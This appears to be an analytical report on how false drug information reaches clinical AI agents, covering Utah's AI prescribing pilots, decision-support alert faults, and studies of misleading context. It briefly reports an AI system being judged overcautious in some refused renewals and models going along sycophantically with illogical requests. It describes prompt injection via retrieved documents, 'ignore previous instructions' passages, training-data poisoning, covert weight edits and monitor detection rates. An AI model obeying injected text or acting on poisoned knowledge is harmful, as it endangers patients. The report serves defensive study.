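A false warning interrupts someone well placed to see that it is wrong. In the medication-route series, three of the false alerts were discovered because doctors complained about them in the box for explaining an override. One doctor pointed out that the drug was eye drops. The paper explains how only one of the three faults that suppressed an alert was discovered. One author happened to see a Facebook advertisement for the varenicline spray and thought to check his hospital's lists.

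When decision-support software fails to show a warning, the doctor sees nothing to report. Doctors would notice the omission only if they remembered that the order should trigger a warning, and those who remember need the warning least. Many warnings also appear rarely for any one doctor, and someone who sees a particular alert twice a year will not find it odd to go eight months without it.

The VA fault could both create false warnings and suppress real ones, so it allows a fairly direct comparison of the two. Staff found the fault through a false warning. But false warnings can also go unnoticed for a long time, especially where doctors override most of the warnings they see. The nurse practitioner who dismissed the false interaction alert had a reasonable explanation, that the patient was already taking the drug. In Oregon, a reminder about heart-disease drugs appeared at least twice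 as often after someone edited its rule, and apparently nobody reported the change.

The QRISK2 calculator always produced a score, and a wrong score of 9% looks as believable as a correct one of 11%.

The table shows how long some of these faults lasted before anyone identified them. The Oregon gaps are minimums, based on alert counts that ran into 2015.

| Fault | Start | Time to discovery | What led to discovery |
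|---|---|---|---|
| QRISK2 code translation | 2009 for the oldest errors | About 7 years | TPP identified it; official accounts do not explain how |
| VA drug numbers | October 2020 | 29 months | A false interaction warning |
| Oregon heart-disease reminder | October 2010 | At least 4 years | Researchers' review of alert counts |
| Oregon flu-vaccine reminder | Winter 2011–12 | At least 3 years | The same review |
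| Oregon reminder to record height in a cancer clinic | March 2014 | More than a year | The same review |
| Varenicline nasal spray | 2021 | Less than 2 years | An advertisement |

These times include only faults that somebody found and wrote about, so they are not a fair sample. Hospitals may fix many other faults within a day and never publish them, and some faults may still be active.

Reviewing doctors' orders, instead of waiting for complaints, can reveal that a warning is missing. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* (Prictor, 2022) describes a large Korean hospital whose new software was supposed to block orders above the maximum dose of certain dangerous drugs. Nine such orders got through during the study. Staff then found and corrected an error in the program, and no more appeared. Monitoring how often each alert appears can also reveal missing warnings. Both methods require someone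 to decide in advance what to count.

### If an agent had been reading the warnings

In all these cases, clinicians still placed the orders. They could ignore a bad reminder, recognise an interaction from memory or ask the patient. The law generally expects them to catch such errors, but no one measured how many they caught. Nobody looked for harm very thoroughly either, so the small amount of recorded harm is weak evidence about whether agents acting on the same data would be safe or dangerous.

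The cases support part of the OWASP scenario by showing that a false statement can enter a source that many sites share and stay there for years, even without an attacker. Removing a warning, as these faults did, would also help an attacker avoid notice, since a false warning might prompt someone to complain. But no software in these cases read a false entry, wrote new treatment guidance from it and persuaded another hospital to adopt that guidance, so evidence for those steps has to come from elsewhere.

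An agent might find such faults sooner than people did, depending on its design. One that compared every drug in the repository with the patient's notes, which no doctor has time to do, might have caught the VA error in the first week. The VA found the error because a person thought the false alert of March 31 was strange and told someone. But an agent designed to clear warnings could have judged that alert irrelevant and carried on with the order.

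An agent could also make errors harder to repair. When TPP fixed the calculator, the wrong scores stayed in patients' records, and the VA's patch left 120,000 patients with wrong data. If an agent had already turned a false severity rating into a treatment protocol, correcting the database would not remove the protocol or any copies at other hospitals.

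## What clinical AI agents do without human approval

By late 2026, AI tools were writing clinic notes, answering doctors' questions and preparing prescriptions for real patients. Utah was the first US state to let an AI system renew prescriptions, and later the first to let an AI system issue new prescriptions. The state also publishes its agreements with the AI companies, so anyone can compare what the systems are allowed to do alone with what the systems have done so far.

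### From drafting notes to changing rules

The least autonomous tools draft text. An ambient scribe listens to a patient's visit and writes the note. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* describes it as one of the fastest-spreading AI tools in medicine. A scribe can't order anything, but if it leaves warfarin out of a note and the doctor doesn't notice, another agent might treat that note as a complete list of the patient's drugs.

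Other tools make recommendations. OpenEvidence answers doctors' medical questions while they work. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical licensing board, lists it among the tools that can already help clinicians. The GPT-4o tool in the Kenyan clinics also belongs at this level, since clinicians were free to ignore its advice and often did.

Doctronic, a New York start-up, has a system that interviews patients who want to renew a prescription and decides whether to recommend the renewal. In the first phase of its Utah pilot, a doctor must authorise each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In later phases the system may send renewals itself. Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne creams and gels, has a similar agreement.

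None of Utah's five pilots allows an AI system to rewrite a hospital's treatment protocol. *Safety, Hallucination, and Failure Modes in Agentic Health AI* (2026), a review that has not been peer-reviewed, mentions intensive-care systems that adjust their own alert thresholds. Such an adjustment would change a rule, but the passage does not name a hospital or product, or specify whether a new threshold applies to one patient or a whole ward.

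| What the AI does | Example | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| **Drafts text** | Ambient scribes | A clinician checks the note |
| **Recommends** | OpenEvidence | A doctor decides whether to use the answer |
| **Prepares an order** | Doctronic, first phase | A doctor authorises each renewal |
| **Carries out an order** | Doctronic and Nolla Health, later phases | Doctors review afterwards, and eventually check only a sample |
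| **Changes a rule for many patients** | Outside the scope of all five Utah pilots | Committees approve protocol changes, as in the hospitals described earlier |

### How Doctronic renews a prescription

The pilot's rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a dose.

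The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system compares the photo with data from Surescripts, a network that carries prescription records, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks about side effects, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests, and checks the patient's other drugs for interactions. If everything fits the guidelines, it recommends the renewal. The patient or pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point.

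The list of about 190 drugs covers common long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, but some drugs on it can be dangerous together. For example, it includes apixaban, which slows clotting, and naproxen, a painkiller that makes bleeding more likely in people who take apixaban. If the interaction data wrongly rated that pair as harmless, the system could renew both for the same patient. The safety plan does not specify which interaction database the system uses.

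A doctor reviewing the request beforehand would probably recognise this well-known danger. But the agreement reduces this review in stages. Doctors must check every renewal in advance for the first 250 patients, and every decision after it is made for the next 1,000. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Random sampling is more likely to find frequent errors than rare ones. Suppose a false severity rating led to 20 wrong renewals in a month. A random 10% sample would have about an 88% chance of including at least one, and a 5% sample about 64%. With three wrong renewals, the chances would be about 27% and 14%. The reviewer would still have to recognise the error, and by then the patient would probably have collected the drug.

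Doctronic calls its product a multi-agent system, and another language model is supposed to judge every patient conversation. This check could catch a careless answer, but probably not a false rating in drug data that both models used.

The agreement also mentions regular updates to the system's guidelines and safety limits. Such an update could affect every later patient, so it resembles the protocol change in OWASP's scenario more than any single renewal does. The state must approve amendments to the proposal in writing, but it is unclear whether a routine update would count as an amendment.

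### What the pilot has found so far

About seven months into Doctronic's AI prescription renewal pilot in Utah, doctors were still authorising every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Some early headlines had given the impression that doctors were no longer involved. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described renewals "without physician involvement", although it also said that doctors were reviewing the first prescriptions.

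In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor disagreed, they asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. At these rates, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommended renewals, including about 65 that the first doctor questioned and about 22 that neither doctor approved.

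The system declined to recommend renewal in the other 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of those decisions overcautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This would help patients who were wrongly refused, but it could also lead the system to approve some requests that should be refused.

These results are encouraging, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. The doctors also judged each renewal from the information the system had gathered. If that information omitted a drug, the doctor and the system could agree and both be wrong, so a high agreement rate is weak evidence that either would detect false data.

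For Nolla's pilot, the state requires at least 95% agreement between the AI and its reviewers before doctors move to checking prescriptions afterwards. Doctronic would meet that threshold with the 97% figure but not with its first-reviewer figure of 91%.

About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated the risks from its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside security testers had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The state concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely and that firm limits prevented the unauthorised supply of controlled drugs.

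That conclusion is reasonable for a patient who answers honestly, but less reassuring for the OWASP scenario, which starts with a malicious update. The state's summary also does not establish whether the weaknesses could affect anyone other than the person misusing the system.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the agreement only after it was made, wrote to the state in April calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that month that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. That review addresses the board's concern about oversight only during the first phase.

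The state later changed the terms. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs must now reach 250 prescriptions and get the office's approval before moving to the second phase. This is an improvement, because 250 renewals of blood-pressure tablets would reveal very little about how the system handles drugs that affect clotting. But even after 250 renewals without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

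The state also removed two drugs from the list, butalbital and flecainide. Butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, can cause dependence. Flecainide treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones. Both drugs were on the list when the state signed the agreement, so the original vetting had either missed these risks or judged them differently.

How much patient information the system should have is also an open question. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether to require access to the health record held by the patient's usual clinic. The state's slides for the licensing board list "improved EHR and continuity of care requirements" among the changes to the pilot. The record could reveal a diagnosis the patient forgot to mention, but it would also be another possible source of errors, such as the missing splenectomies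 described earlier.

### New prescriptions and treatment plans

Utah then let AI start a treatment. Nolla Health began offering prescriptions on October 5, 2026. Its app scores a patient's acne from photographs of the face, considers their medical history and chooses among eight drugs applied to the skin. It must stop or make a referral for some patients, including those who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding.

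Two doctors must approve each prescription in the first phase of Nolla's acne pilot in Utah, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported that this phase would cover the first 100 patients. The app would then send prescriptions for the next 400 patients without prior approval, with weekly reviews afterwards, and doctors would eventually check at least 10% of prescriptions each month. Nolla's system has more authority than Doctronic's because it chooses the drug, but a wrong choice would usually do less damage, since the most likely side effects are dryness, redness and peeling.

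The other three pilots also begin with human review. Legion Health's system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs that are not controlled substances, and August AI's system renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. Expect Fitness uses AI to assign a diagnosis code and draft pelvic-floor exercises, which a physical therapist checks in the first phase. When the state prepared its slides for the licensing board, it was also considering about 40 new proposals.

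### The dispute over approval

The main argument for letting these systems act alone is that many patients wait too long for a doctor. Doctronic's proposal states that all but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Medical Economics (2026) cites a projected national shortage of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036, and reports that new patients in large US cities wait an average of about 26 days for an appointment. A patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets during that wait may stop taking them. Doctronic charged $4 for a renewal at launch, compared with $39 for a video visit.

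Clinicians also often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, according to Doctronic, so the AI's questions could be more thorough than the usual process. Oskowitz went much further and called the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but the company's best-known figure doesn't support that. In its own study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, the AI's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of cases. The study didn't cover renewals, and agreement with doctors can't show that the AI is safer than they are.

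John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, warned that AI used without a physician's input poses serious risks to patients. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, objected that when a patient comes in for a prescription renewal and mentions a headache or a rash, the clinician has to work out whether the drug caused it. Doctronic's system asks about side effects, but patients may not mention a symptom they don't connect with the drug.

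The system could improve access to care enough to justify testing, but its benefits remain unproven. The only evidence for them in the state's status report was anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more thorough medical histories. Doctors also still have to authorise every renewal, so the system saves less time than the company hopes it eventually will.

The argument is much weaker for changes to protocols. A slow prescription renewal can leave a patient without a drug, but a hospital can usually keep using its existing protocol while it waits for a committee to approve a change. Urgent safety corrections are an exception.

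### Automated insulin delivery

For years, people with diabetes have used automated insulin delivery systems that adjust doses without anyone approving each change. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm adjusts how much insulin a pump delivers. Regulators assess the device before it goes on sale, a clinician helps set it up for the patient, and the software keeps its adjustments within fixed limits. Many systems still rely on the patient to enter meals.

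The pump also gets rapid feedback. If it delivers too little insulin, the patient's glucose rises and the next readings show it. An agent that wrongly accepts a drug pair as safe may get no signal until a patient bleeds, and perhaps not even then if nobody connects the bleeding with the drugs. One pump's adjustments do not become advice for other patients, though a faulty software release could spread the same error to many pumps at once.

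Doctronic's system has some of the same protections. It has a fixed list of drugs and cannot change a dose. But it depends on outside prescription data and on the patient's answers, and it does not measure the drug's effects afterwards.

### Shared data and shared guidance

Doctronic and August AI both check prescriptions against Surescripts data. If a fault like the one in the VA repository gave both systems the wrong drug for a patient, they could make the same mistake without exchanging a message. The same could happen at hospitals that buy the same agent. Relay spread would require the agents to exchange guidance.

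As of early November 2026, none of the five Utah pilots lets an agent adopt a treatment protocol from another hospital, with or without review. Each agreement covers one product from a company that treats individual patients. Utah is only one state, and hospitals elsewhere could have undisclosed arrangements. Researchers have proposed agents that learn from one another across hospitals.

But Utah's programme is moving closer to hospitals. Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reported in October that the state had signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test AI tools and report back. Holland & Knight described these as agreements for future pilots. If either organisation lets an agent edit order sets, the terms will need to specify who approves the edits and whether they can be shared outside the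 hospital.

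## How false drug information reaches an agent

The AI systems in Utah rely mainly on prescription records and patients' answers. A hospital agent could have more sources, such as a drug-interaction database, a library of guidelines, a patient's notes and its own notes from earlier tasks. It would also draw on what its language model learned in training. A false statement could enter through any of these sources, and the entry point affects how many patients the statement reaches, how long it lasts and who could notice it.

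### A supplier's database update

An agent that looks up warfarin and co-trimoxazole in a drug database is likely to accept the entry it receives, because its designers connected it to the database so that it would not have to rely on the model's memory.

But a language model, unlike older software, has probably read about this interaction many times in training, so it could notice that a rating of harmless is wrong. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models hold on to medical knowledge when they read something that contradicts it. The test put 10,932 medical questions to 11 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model answered a question normally and then again with one false sentence added in support of a wrong answer. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Of the questions that models had first answered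 correctly, they got 51.5% wrong the second time.

A higher exam score did not guarantee more resistance to the false sentence. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on the original questions (83.5% against 81.3%), but when the false sentence was added, it got 65.0% of the questions it had answered correctly wrong, compared with 36.1% for GPT-5.4. Longer reasoning helped some models and made others worse.

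False sentences that appeared to come from an authority, such as a guideline or a discharge note, overturned 69.5% of correct answers, compared with 65.2% for neutral statements and 18.5% for patients' claims. Invented exceptions and false numerical thresholds were also much more effective than striking but irrelevant details. A corrupted database entry would probably be among the more dangerous types, since it is neutral in tone and works like a rule.

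These figures may overstate the problem. Clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed a sample of the questions and judged that the original answer was still correct in 84.3% of cases after the false sentence was added, so some of the changed answers may have been reasonable. A model answering exam questions might also treat the added sentence as part of the question. When the models were given a true sentence supporting the right answer and false sentences supporting all the other answers, they changed only 18.7% of their correct answers. An agent that also consulted an accurate source would probably do better than one that read only the corrupted entry.

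A database entry may be persuasive partly because it is short. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared two kinds of false sentence on the same 8,627 questions. One gave made-up clinical evidence for a wrong answer, and the other only asserted that the answer was right. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 21% of the time after the evidence and 49% of the time after the assertion. Two other models showed the same pattern. A database's severity rating is much closer to the assertion, because it gives a conclusion without the reasons.

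The person reviewing an agent's work may not learn what influenced it. On a subset of 1,153 questions, GPT-5.4's visible answer did not mention the false assertion 87% of the time. A pharmacist reviewing an agent's proposal to change the protocol for urinary infections might therefore read a fluent justification that doesn't mention the severity rating behind it.

Ordinary programming mistakes can have the same effect as a bad entry. In one experimental system, several agents draft a care plan for a pharmacist. Its developers accidentally deleted the safety check for warfarin and co-trimoxazole while reorganising their code, according to the failure log they kept in early 2026. All the patients were invented, so the mistake put nobody at risk. The developers restored the check and added a broader rule that requires an interaction assessment for anyone taking two or more drugs.

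A wrong rating might last only a week if the supplier spots it before the next release, but the wrong drug numbers at the VA lasted 29 months. The supplier's editors are best placed to notice a wrong rating, followed by pharmacists who know the drug pair.

### A retrieved document

Many medical AI tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the tool searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input before it answers. The collection might contain guidelines, drug labels and the hospital's own protocols. Designers want the model to favor these passages over what it learned in training, so it tends to treat them as reliable. According to *HealthContradict*, a 2026 study of conflicting medical sources, work on medical retrieval has concentrated on finding relevant passages. Checking for relevance offers little protection against false information,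 because a false guideline on warfarin is still highly relevant to a question about warfarin.

Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, tested 13 models with unsafe instructions in either the user's question or a retrieved document, such as a fake guideline update. Another language model graded the harm each answer could cause. When the instruction was in the question, 64.2% to 98.5% of answers were seriously harmful, depending on the model. When it was in a document, the range was 1.6% to 64.1%, and the four highest rates all belonged to models adapted for medicine. Even the best model gave an answer with at least moderate potential for harm in 53.1% of the document cases.

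The results from *MPIB* differ from those from *MedMisBench*, where patients' claims had much less influence than official-looking text. This is probably because the attacks in *MPIB* were instructions. Models are designed to follow instructions from their users, but not to treat a patient as an authority on medicine.

The harm rates in *MPIB* are rough because the grading model produced unusable output for 27.2% of the attack cases, and Lee and colleagues counted all of those as harmful. Most of the models tested were also fairly old by 2026. Every test started with the bad document already retrieved, whereas a real attacker would first have to get it into the hospital's collection and make it rank highly enough for the agent to read it.

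An agent can also pick up false drug information without anyone intending it, because a guideline may be out of date. For example, an agent that retrieved British statin advice from before 2014 would find a risk threshold that was once correct. Unless the passage included its date, the agent might not be able to tell that a newer threshold had replaced it.

Retrieval software can also create an error from an accurate document. It usually splits long documents into searchable passages, and the 2026 developer log records splits in the middle of sentences and dosing tables. Suppose one passage ends with a table's column headings, which list levels of kidney function, and the next begins with the doses. An agent that retrieves only the second passage gets the correct doses without the kidney function each one applies to. The developers rebuilt the collection as 25,088 passages and kept 1,234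 tables whole.

The same log records searches that missed what the agent needed. The collection contained tables for dosing digoxin, a heart drug, in patients with kidney disease, but the search ranked them too low for the agent to see. Searches about warfarin also returned labels for rivaroxaban, a different blood thinner. Every document was correct, so checking them for false statements would not reveal either problem. Someone would have to compare the agent's answer with the original page.

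A bad passage can stay in use until someone rebuilds the search index, even after the hospital has replaced the original file. Letting the agent check other sources can help. Zhou and colleagues gave two Gemini models a web search tool for an especially difficult set of questions and had them check their sources. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of correct answers overturned by a false sentence fell from 81.5% to 16.1%. For the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share was still 40.7%.

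### Text in the patient record

An agent reading a patient's record finds notes, letters and test results from many people. It has good reason to trust these documents, since most of the people who wrote them examined the patient, which the agent cannot do.

Clinicians often copy text from an earlier note to save time. Linzmayer and Elhadad describe how a wrong diagnosis can pass from note to note until it reads as confirmed history. Drug information could spread the same way. For example, a surgeon might write that a patient has stopped taking warfarin before an operation. The patient restarts it a week later, but colleagues copy the old sentence into the next six notes. An agent could treat those notes as six separate confirmations that the patient does not take warfarin, and might then fail to check whether co-trimoxazole interacts with warfarin.

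Copying can also hide who made a claim. In the study by Linzmayer and Elhadad, a false assertion from an apparent authority made GPT-5.4 choose the wrong answer 71 percentage points more often than it otherwise would. The increase was only 4 points when the assertion came from a patient. But a nurse may write down what a patient said, and a doctor may later repeat it in a discharge note without mentioning the patient. The model would then receive the claim in an official document. Neither study followed a claim through such a sequence, so this is an inference from how the models treated each source separately.

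Discounting what patients report can also be dangerous. In the VA case described earlier, the medication data was wrong, and the patient was right about the missing prednisone.

Someone could also tamper with the record or with the conversation that feeds it. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between patients and commercial language models. Prompt injection led to unsafe recommendations in 94.4% of trials, and the most dangerous scenarios involved drugs such as thalidomide in pregnancy. The attacks targeted live conversations, not stored notes, so the figure does not show how often tampering with a record would succeed.

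An error in a patient's record can last for years and follow the patient to other hospitals, but it normally affects only that patient. The patient, a relative or a regular doctor may notice it. Such an error is unlikely to start the OWASP scenario unless an agent revises protocols based on patterns across many records.

### An agent's stored memory

A language model does not retain information between tasks, so developers often give an agent a store of notes. The agent might save a summary of a case, a doctor's preference or a lesson from an earlier mistake. Before a new task, the software finds the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input.

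An agent's saved notes can preserve a database error after the supplier has corrected it. Suppose the agent reads the false severity rating on Monday and saves a note that the two drugs are compatible. The supplier corrects the database on Tuesday, but on Wednesday the agent finds its own note and does not query the database again. If the note has no link to the original entry, even an engineer who reads it may not realise that it is out of date.

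The agent could also save a false lesson from a sound decision. A doctor might approve co-trimoxazole for one patient on warfarin after reducing the dose and arranging extra INR tests. The agent could save this as a general note that the hospital's doctors accept the combination, leaving out the precautions that made the order safe.

The evidence for this entry point is much weaker than for the others. *MedMisBench* and *MPIB* present each question separately, so neither tests what happens when an agent saves a false statement and reads it again weeks later. A neutral note that resembles a rule would probably be persuasive, judging by the results for similar text. It is harder to guess whether a model gives its own notes more weight than a guideline.

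A false note affects only one patient if the agent keeps separate notes for each, but it could affect everyone a hospital's agents treat if they all share one store of notes. Clinicians would rarely have a reason to open that store, and the engineers who maintain it may not recognise a dangerous drug combination.

### The model's training data

When an agent answers from what its model learned in training, it doesn't read a document, so there is no source passage to check.

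Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on AI training data in a *Nature Medicine* paper, which AHRQ's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises. They placed false, AI-written medical articles in The Pile, a large collection of text that developers use to train language models. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) with vaccine misinformation took 2,000 articles and led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content.

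NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, reported that only 0.001% of the training text was false and that standard medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. Its account mentions GPT-4 and Llama 2 as targets, but outsiders cannot retrain GPT-4, so the team presumably trained the poisoned models itself. TechSpot pointed out that misinformation already online could have a similar effect without any attacker.

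The increase in harmful content was modest, and a false claim about one drug pair might be more or less effective than general misinformation about vaccines. Many accurate descriptions of warfarin and co-trimoxazole online would compete with the false ones, but there might be very few accurate descriptions of an obscure pair.

Someone with access to a finished model can insert false information more directly, by changing the model itself. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers inserted false biomedical facts by altering 1.1% of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. They validated the method on 1,025 false facts, and the model's performance on other biomedical tasks did not decline. A hospital that downloaded an altered copy of a free model could therefore get normal results when testing it.

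Models also invent facts that no document contains. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) tested 1,500 medical chatbots that people had built on OpenAI's platform by asking each one a clinical question five times. Between 25% and 30% scored below 0.8 out of 1 on a measure of factual accuracy, though one question is weak evidence of a chatbot's overall accuracy. Among the 1,000 most popular chatbots, accuracy had little connection with the number of conversations or the reviews. Users apparently did not notice the errors, perhaps because invented medical statements are usually fluent and use the right terms.

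An agent may also cite a real source for a claim the source does not support. According to the 2026 developer log, about 5% of the citations that passed a check still named the wrong source. Chanda and colleagues found that citations can make doctors more willing to accept wrong advice, so even a small rate of false citations could matter.

Testing for false knowledge by asking a model directly, for example whether the two drugs are safe together, can mislead, as Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, such as that Berlin is the capital of France, with 1,000 statements for each fact. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases. The researchers then used the models in a game where a model answered seven yes-or-no questions about which groups of cities contained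 the capital, and a fixed rule turned its answers into a choice among eight cities.

Training on false statements made the false capital the final choice in the game only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than training on true statements did. But accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, partly because a mixture of true and false answers could lead to a third city that was also wrong. A small model that had seen fewer false statements switched from the true capital to the false one in 63 games. In 26 of those games, it still preferred the true capital when asked directly. Further training on true statements restored the direct answers but not the decisions in the game.

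The result suggests that a hospital should test an agent on the task it will perform, although the test involved capitals rather than drug interactions and most of the models were small. An agent might correctly describe the danger of combining warfarin and co-trimoxazole but still draft a protocol that allows the combination.

False information learned in training stays in a model until the developer retrains it or the hospital replaces it, and it reaches every hospital that uses the model. But corrupting training data is a slow and unpredictable way to attack. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 review, describes instructions hidden in retrieved pages or clinical notes as often a more pressing threat to tools already in use.

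### Why a plausible sentence is hard to filter

A hidden command looks out of place in a medical document because guidelines do not normally tell software to ignore its previous instructions. A filter can search for such language without any medical information. But a sentence that wrongly describes two drugs as compatible has the same form as thousands of correct sentences about other drugs. The filter needs accurate information about those two drugs to reject it.

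One defence in *MPIB* used a small language model to neutralise instructions in retrieved documents. The rate of seriously harmful answers fell for eight of the 13 models, stayed the same for three and rose for two. Some of these changes were only one or two answers. In *MedMisBench*, a warning that the added text might be false or misleading reduced the share of overturned answers by 10.1 to 14.0 percentage points, but most of the problem remained.

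Models can also fail to object to a claim that they know enough to reject. *When Helpfulness Backfires* used a set of 550 common drugs and found that models did not reliably refuse illogical medical requests, even when they could identify the error. The paper attributes this to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user.

An agent that dismissed every surprising database update would miss genuine corrections as well as false claims. True information can improve a model's answers. Linzmayer and Elhadad also tested adding true sentences to the questions, and all three models then chose the right answer more than 88% of the time, including one that had managed only 47% without them.

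A second model could check the first for signs that something had influenced its decisions. When given an open model's full reasoning and guidance on what to look for, such a monitor caught 78% of the corrupted decisions and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound ones. It caught at most 32% when it saw only the final answers. Companies that sell the most capable models generally withhold the full reasoning, so a hospital might have only the answers to check.

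Alber and colleagues checked models' answers against a knowledge graph, a structured map of established medical relationships, and detected 91.9% of the harmful content. That would still miss about 8%. The method also needs a graph that does not draw on the same corrupted database as the agent.

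## How a team of agents accepts and repeats a false claim

When a false statement reaches one agent, other agents may still challenge it. Developers often build medical AI as a team of agents in different roles, such as cardiologist and pharmacist, partly so that the agents can catch each other's mistakes. How well this works depends largely on whether the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

### When a vote helps

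Suppose five agents vote on whether a patient on warfarin can safely take co-trimoxazole, and that each agent is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when at least three agents are wrong. Exactly three are wrong 5.12% of the time (10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², because there are ten ways to pick three agents out of five), exactly four 0.64% (5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8), and all five 0.03% (0.2⁵). The majority is therefore wrong 5.8% of the time. With eleven agents, this would fall to about 1.2%.

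Now suppose the agents all read the same record, and it misleads all of them 20% of the time. In those cases they vote unanimously for the wrong answer, and adding more agents doesn't make these errors less frequent.

In real teams, errors are probably neither fully independent nor fully shared. If all five answers came from a shared source in half of the cases and the errors were independent in the other half, the majority would be wrong about 12.9% of the time. Agents built on the same language model also share its knowledge gaps, so they can make the same errors even when every document they read is correct.

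### One false passage that every agent reads

*The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) tested two medical agent systems by adding a false passage to the record that all the agents read. One system, MDAgents, rates how complex a case is and gives it to a single clinician agent, a team of specialists or several teams. In the other, MedAgents, specialist agents each analyse the case, then combine their analyses in a report, which they vote on and revise until they agree. The researchers ran both systems on Qwen3.8-27B and MDAgents also on Llama-3.3-70B, both of which anyone can download. For comparison, they gave the same cases to a single agent.

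The main test used 591 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam. Each attack added one passage to the end of the case, arguing for a randomly chosen wrong answer. Of the eight kinds of passage, two gave the model orders, for example to ignore its previous instructions. The other six tried to persuade it, with an invented study, the supposed consensus of a specialist team or a fake alert from decision-support software. An attack succeeded if the system answered a question correctly without the passage but gave the attacker's answer with it.

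The table gives the success rates for all eight passages together and for four of them separately.

| System | All eight | Direct command | Invented study | Expert consensus | Fake software alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, Qwen | 28.7% | 79.5% | 19.6% | 36.9% | 25.0% |
| MDAgents, Qwen | 26.8% | 57.6% | 23.7% | 38.3% | 23.9% |
| MedAgents, Qwen | 21.7% | 51.7% | 15.0% | 27.7% | 17.0% |
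| Single agent, Llama | 52.2% | 99.6% | 60.0% | 44.9% | 25.4% |
| MDAgents, Llama | 60.9% | 99.8% | 74.6% | 53.4% | 34.7% |

With Qwen, MDAgents did slightly better than a single agent overall, but only because it resisted the direct command more often. Across the six persuasive passages it did slightly worse, changing an average of 25.0% of its correct answers, against 24.4% for the single agent. With Llama, MDAgents was clearly worse than a single agent. MedAgents resisted persuasion better, at 18.0%, perhaps because its specialists keep revising their report until they agree, but it still gave the attacker's answer in about one case in five.

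MDAgents may resemble a single agent partly because it sometimes uses only one, but its teams were vulnerable too. When the agents ran on Llama without the false passage, most agents in a team agreed on a wrong answer in about one record in five. With the passage, this happened in almost two thirds of records, and the wrong answer was nearly always the attacker's.

The fake software alert comes closest to the OWASP scenario, because it presents a wrong recommendation as the output of a hospital system. It was less effective than the expert consensus in all five set-ups, but it changed 17% to 35% of correct answers. With Qwen, it was slightly more effective than the invented study.

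Attacks still succeeded when both systems ran on MedGemma-27B, which Google trained further on medical data. On 100 of the questions, the success rate was 53.7% for MDAgents and 44.9% for MedAgents. When the systems ran on Qwen, the false sentences from *MedMisBench* changed 25.5% to 36.1% of MDAgents' correct answers, depending on the set of questions, and 16.3% to 24.6% of MedAgents' correct answers on smaller samples.

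### Checking the claim separately

The models were often capable of rejecting the false passage. Sakib and colleagues took the cases in which a system had followed the passage and asked the same model to check the passage against the patient's symptoms and test results. The model rejected it in 84% to 89% of these cases.

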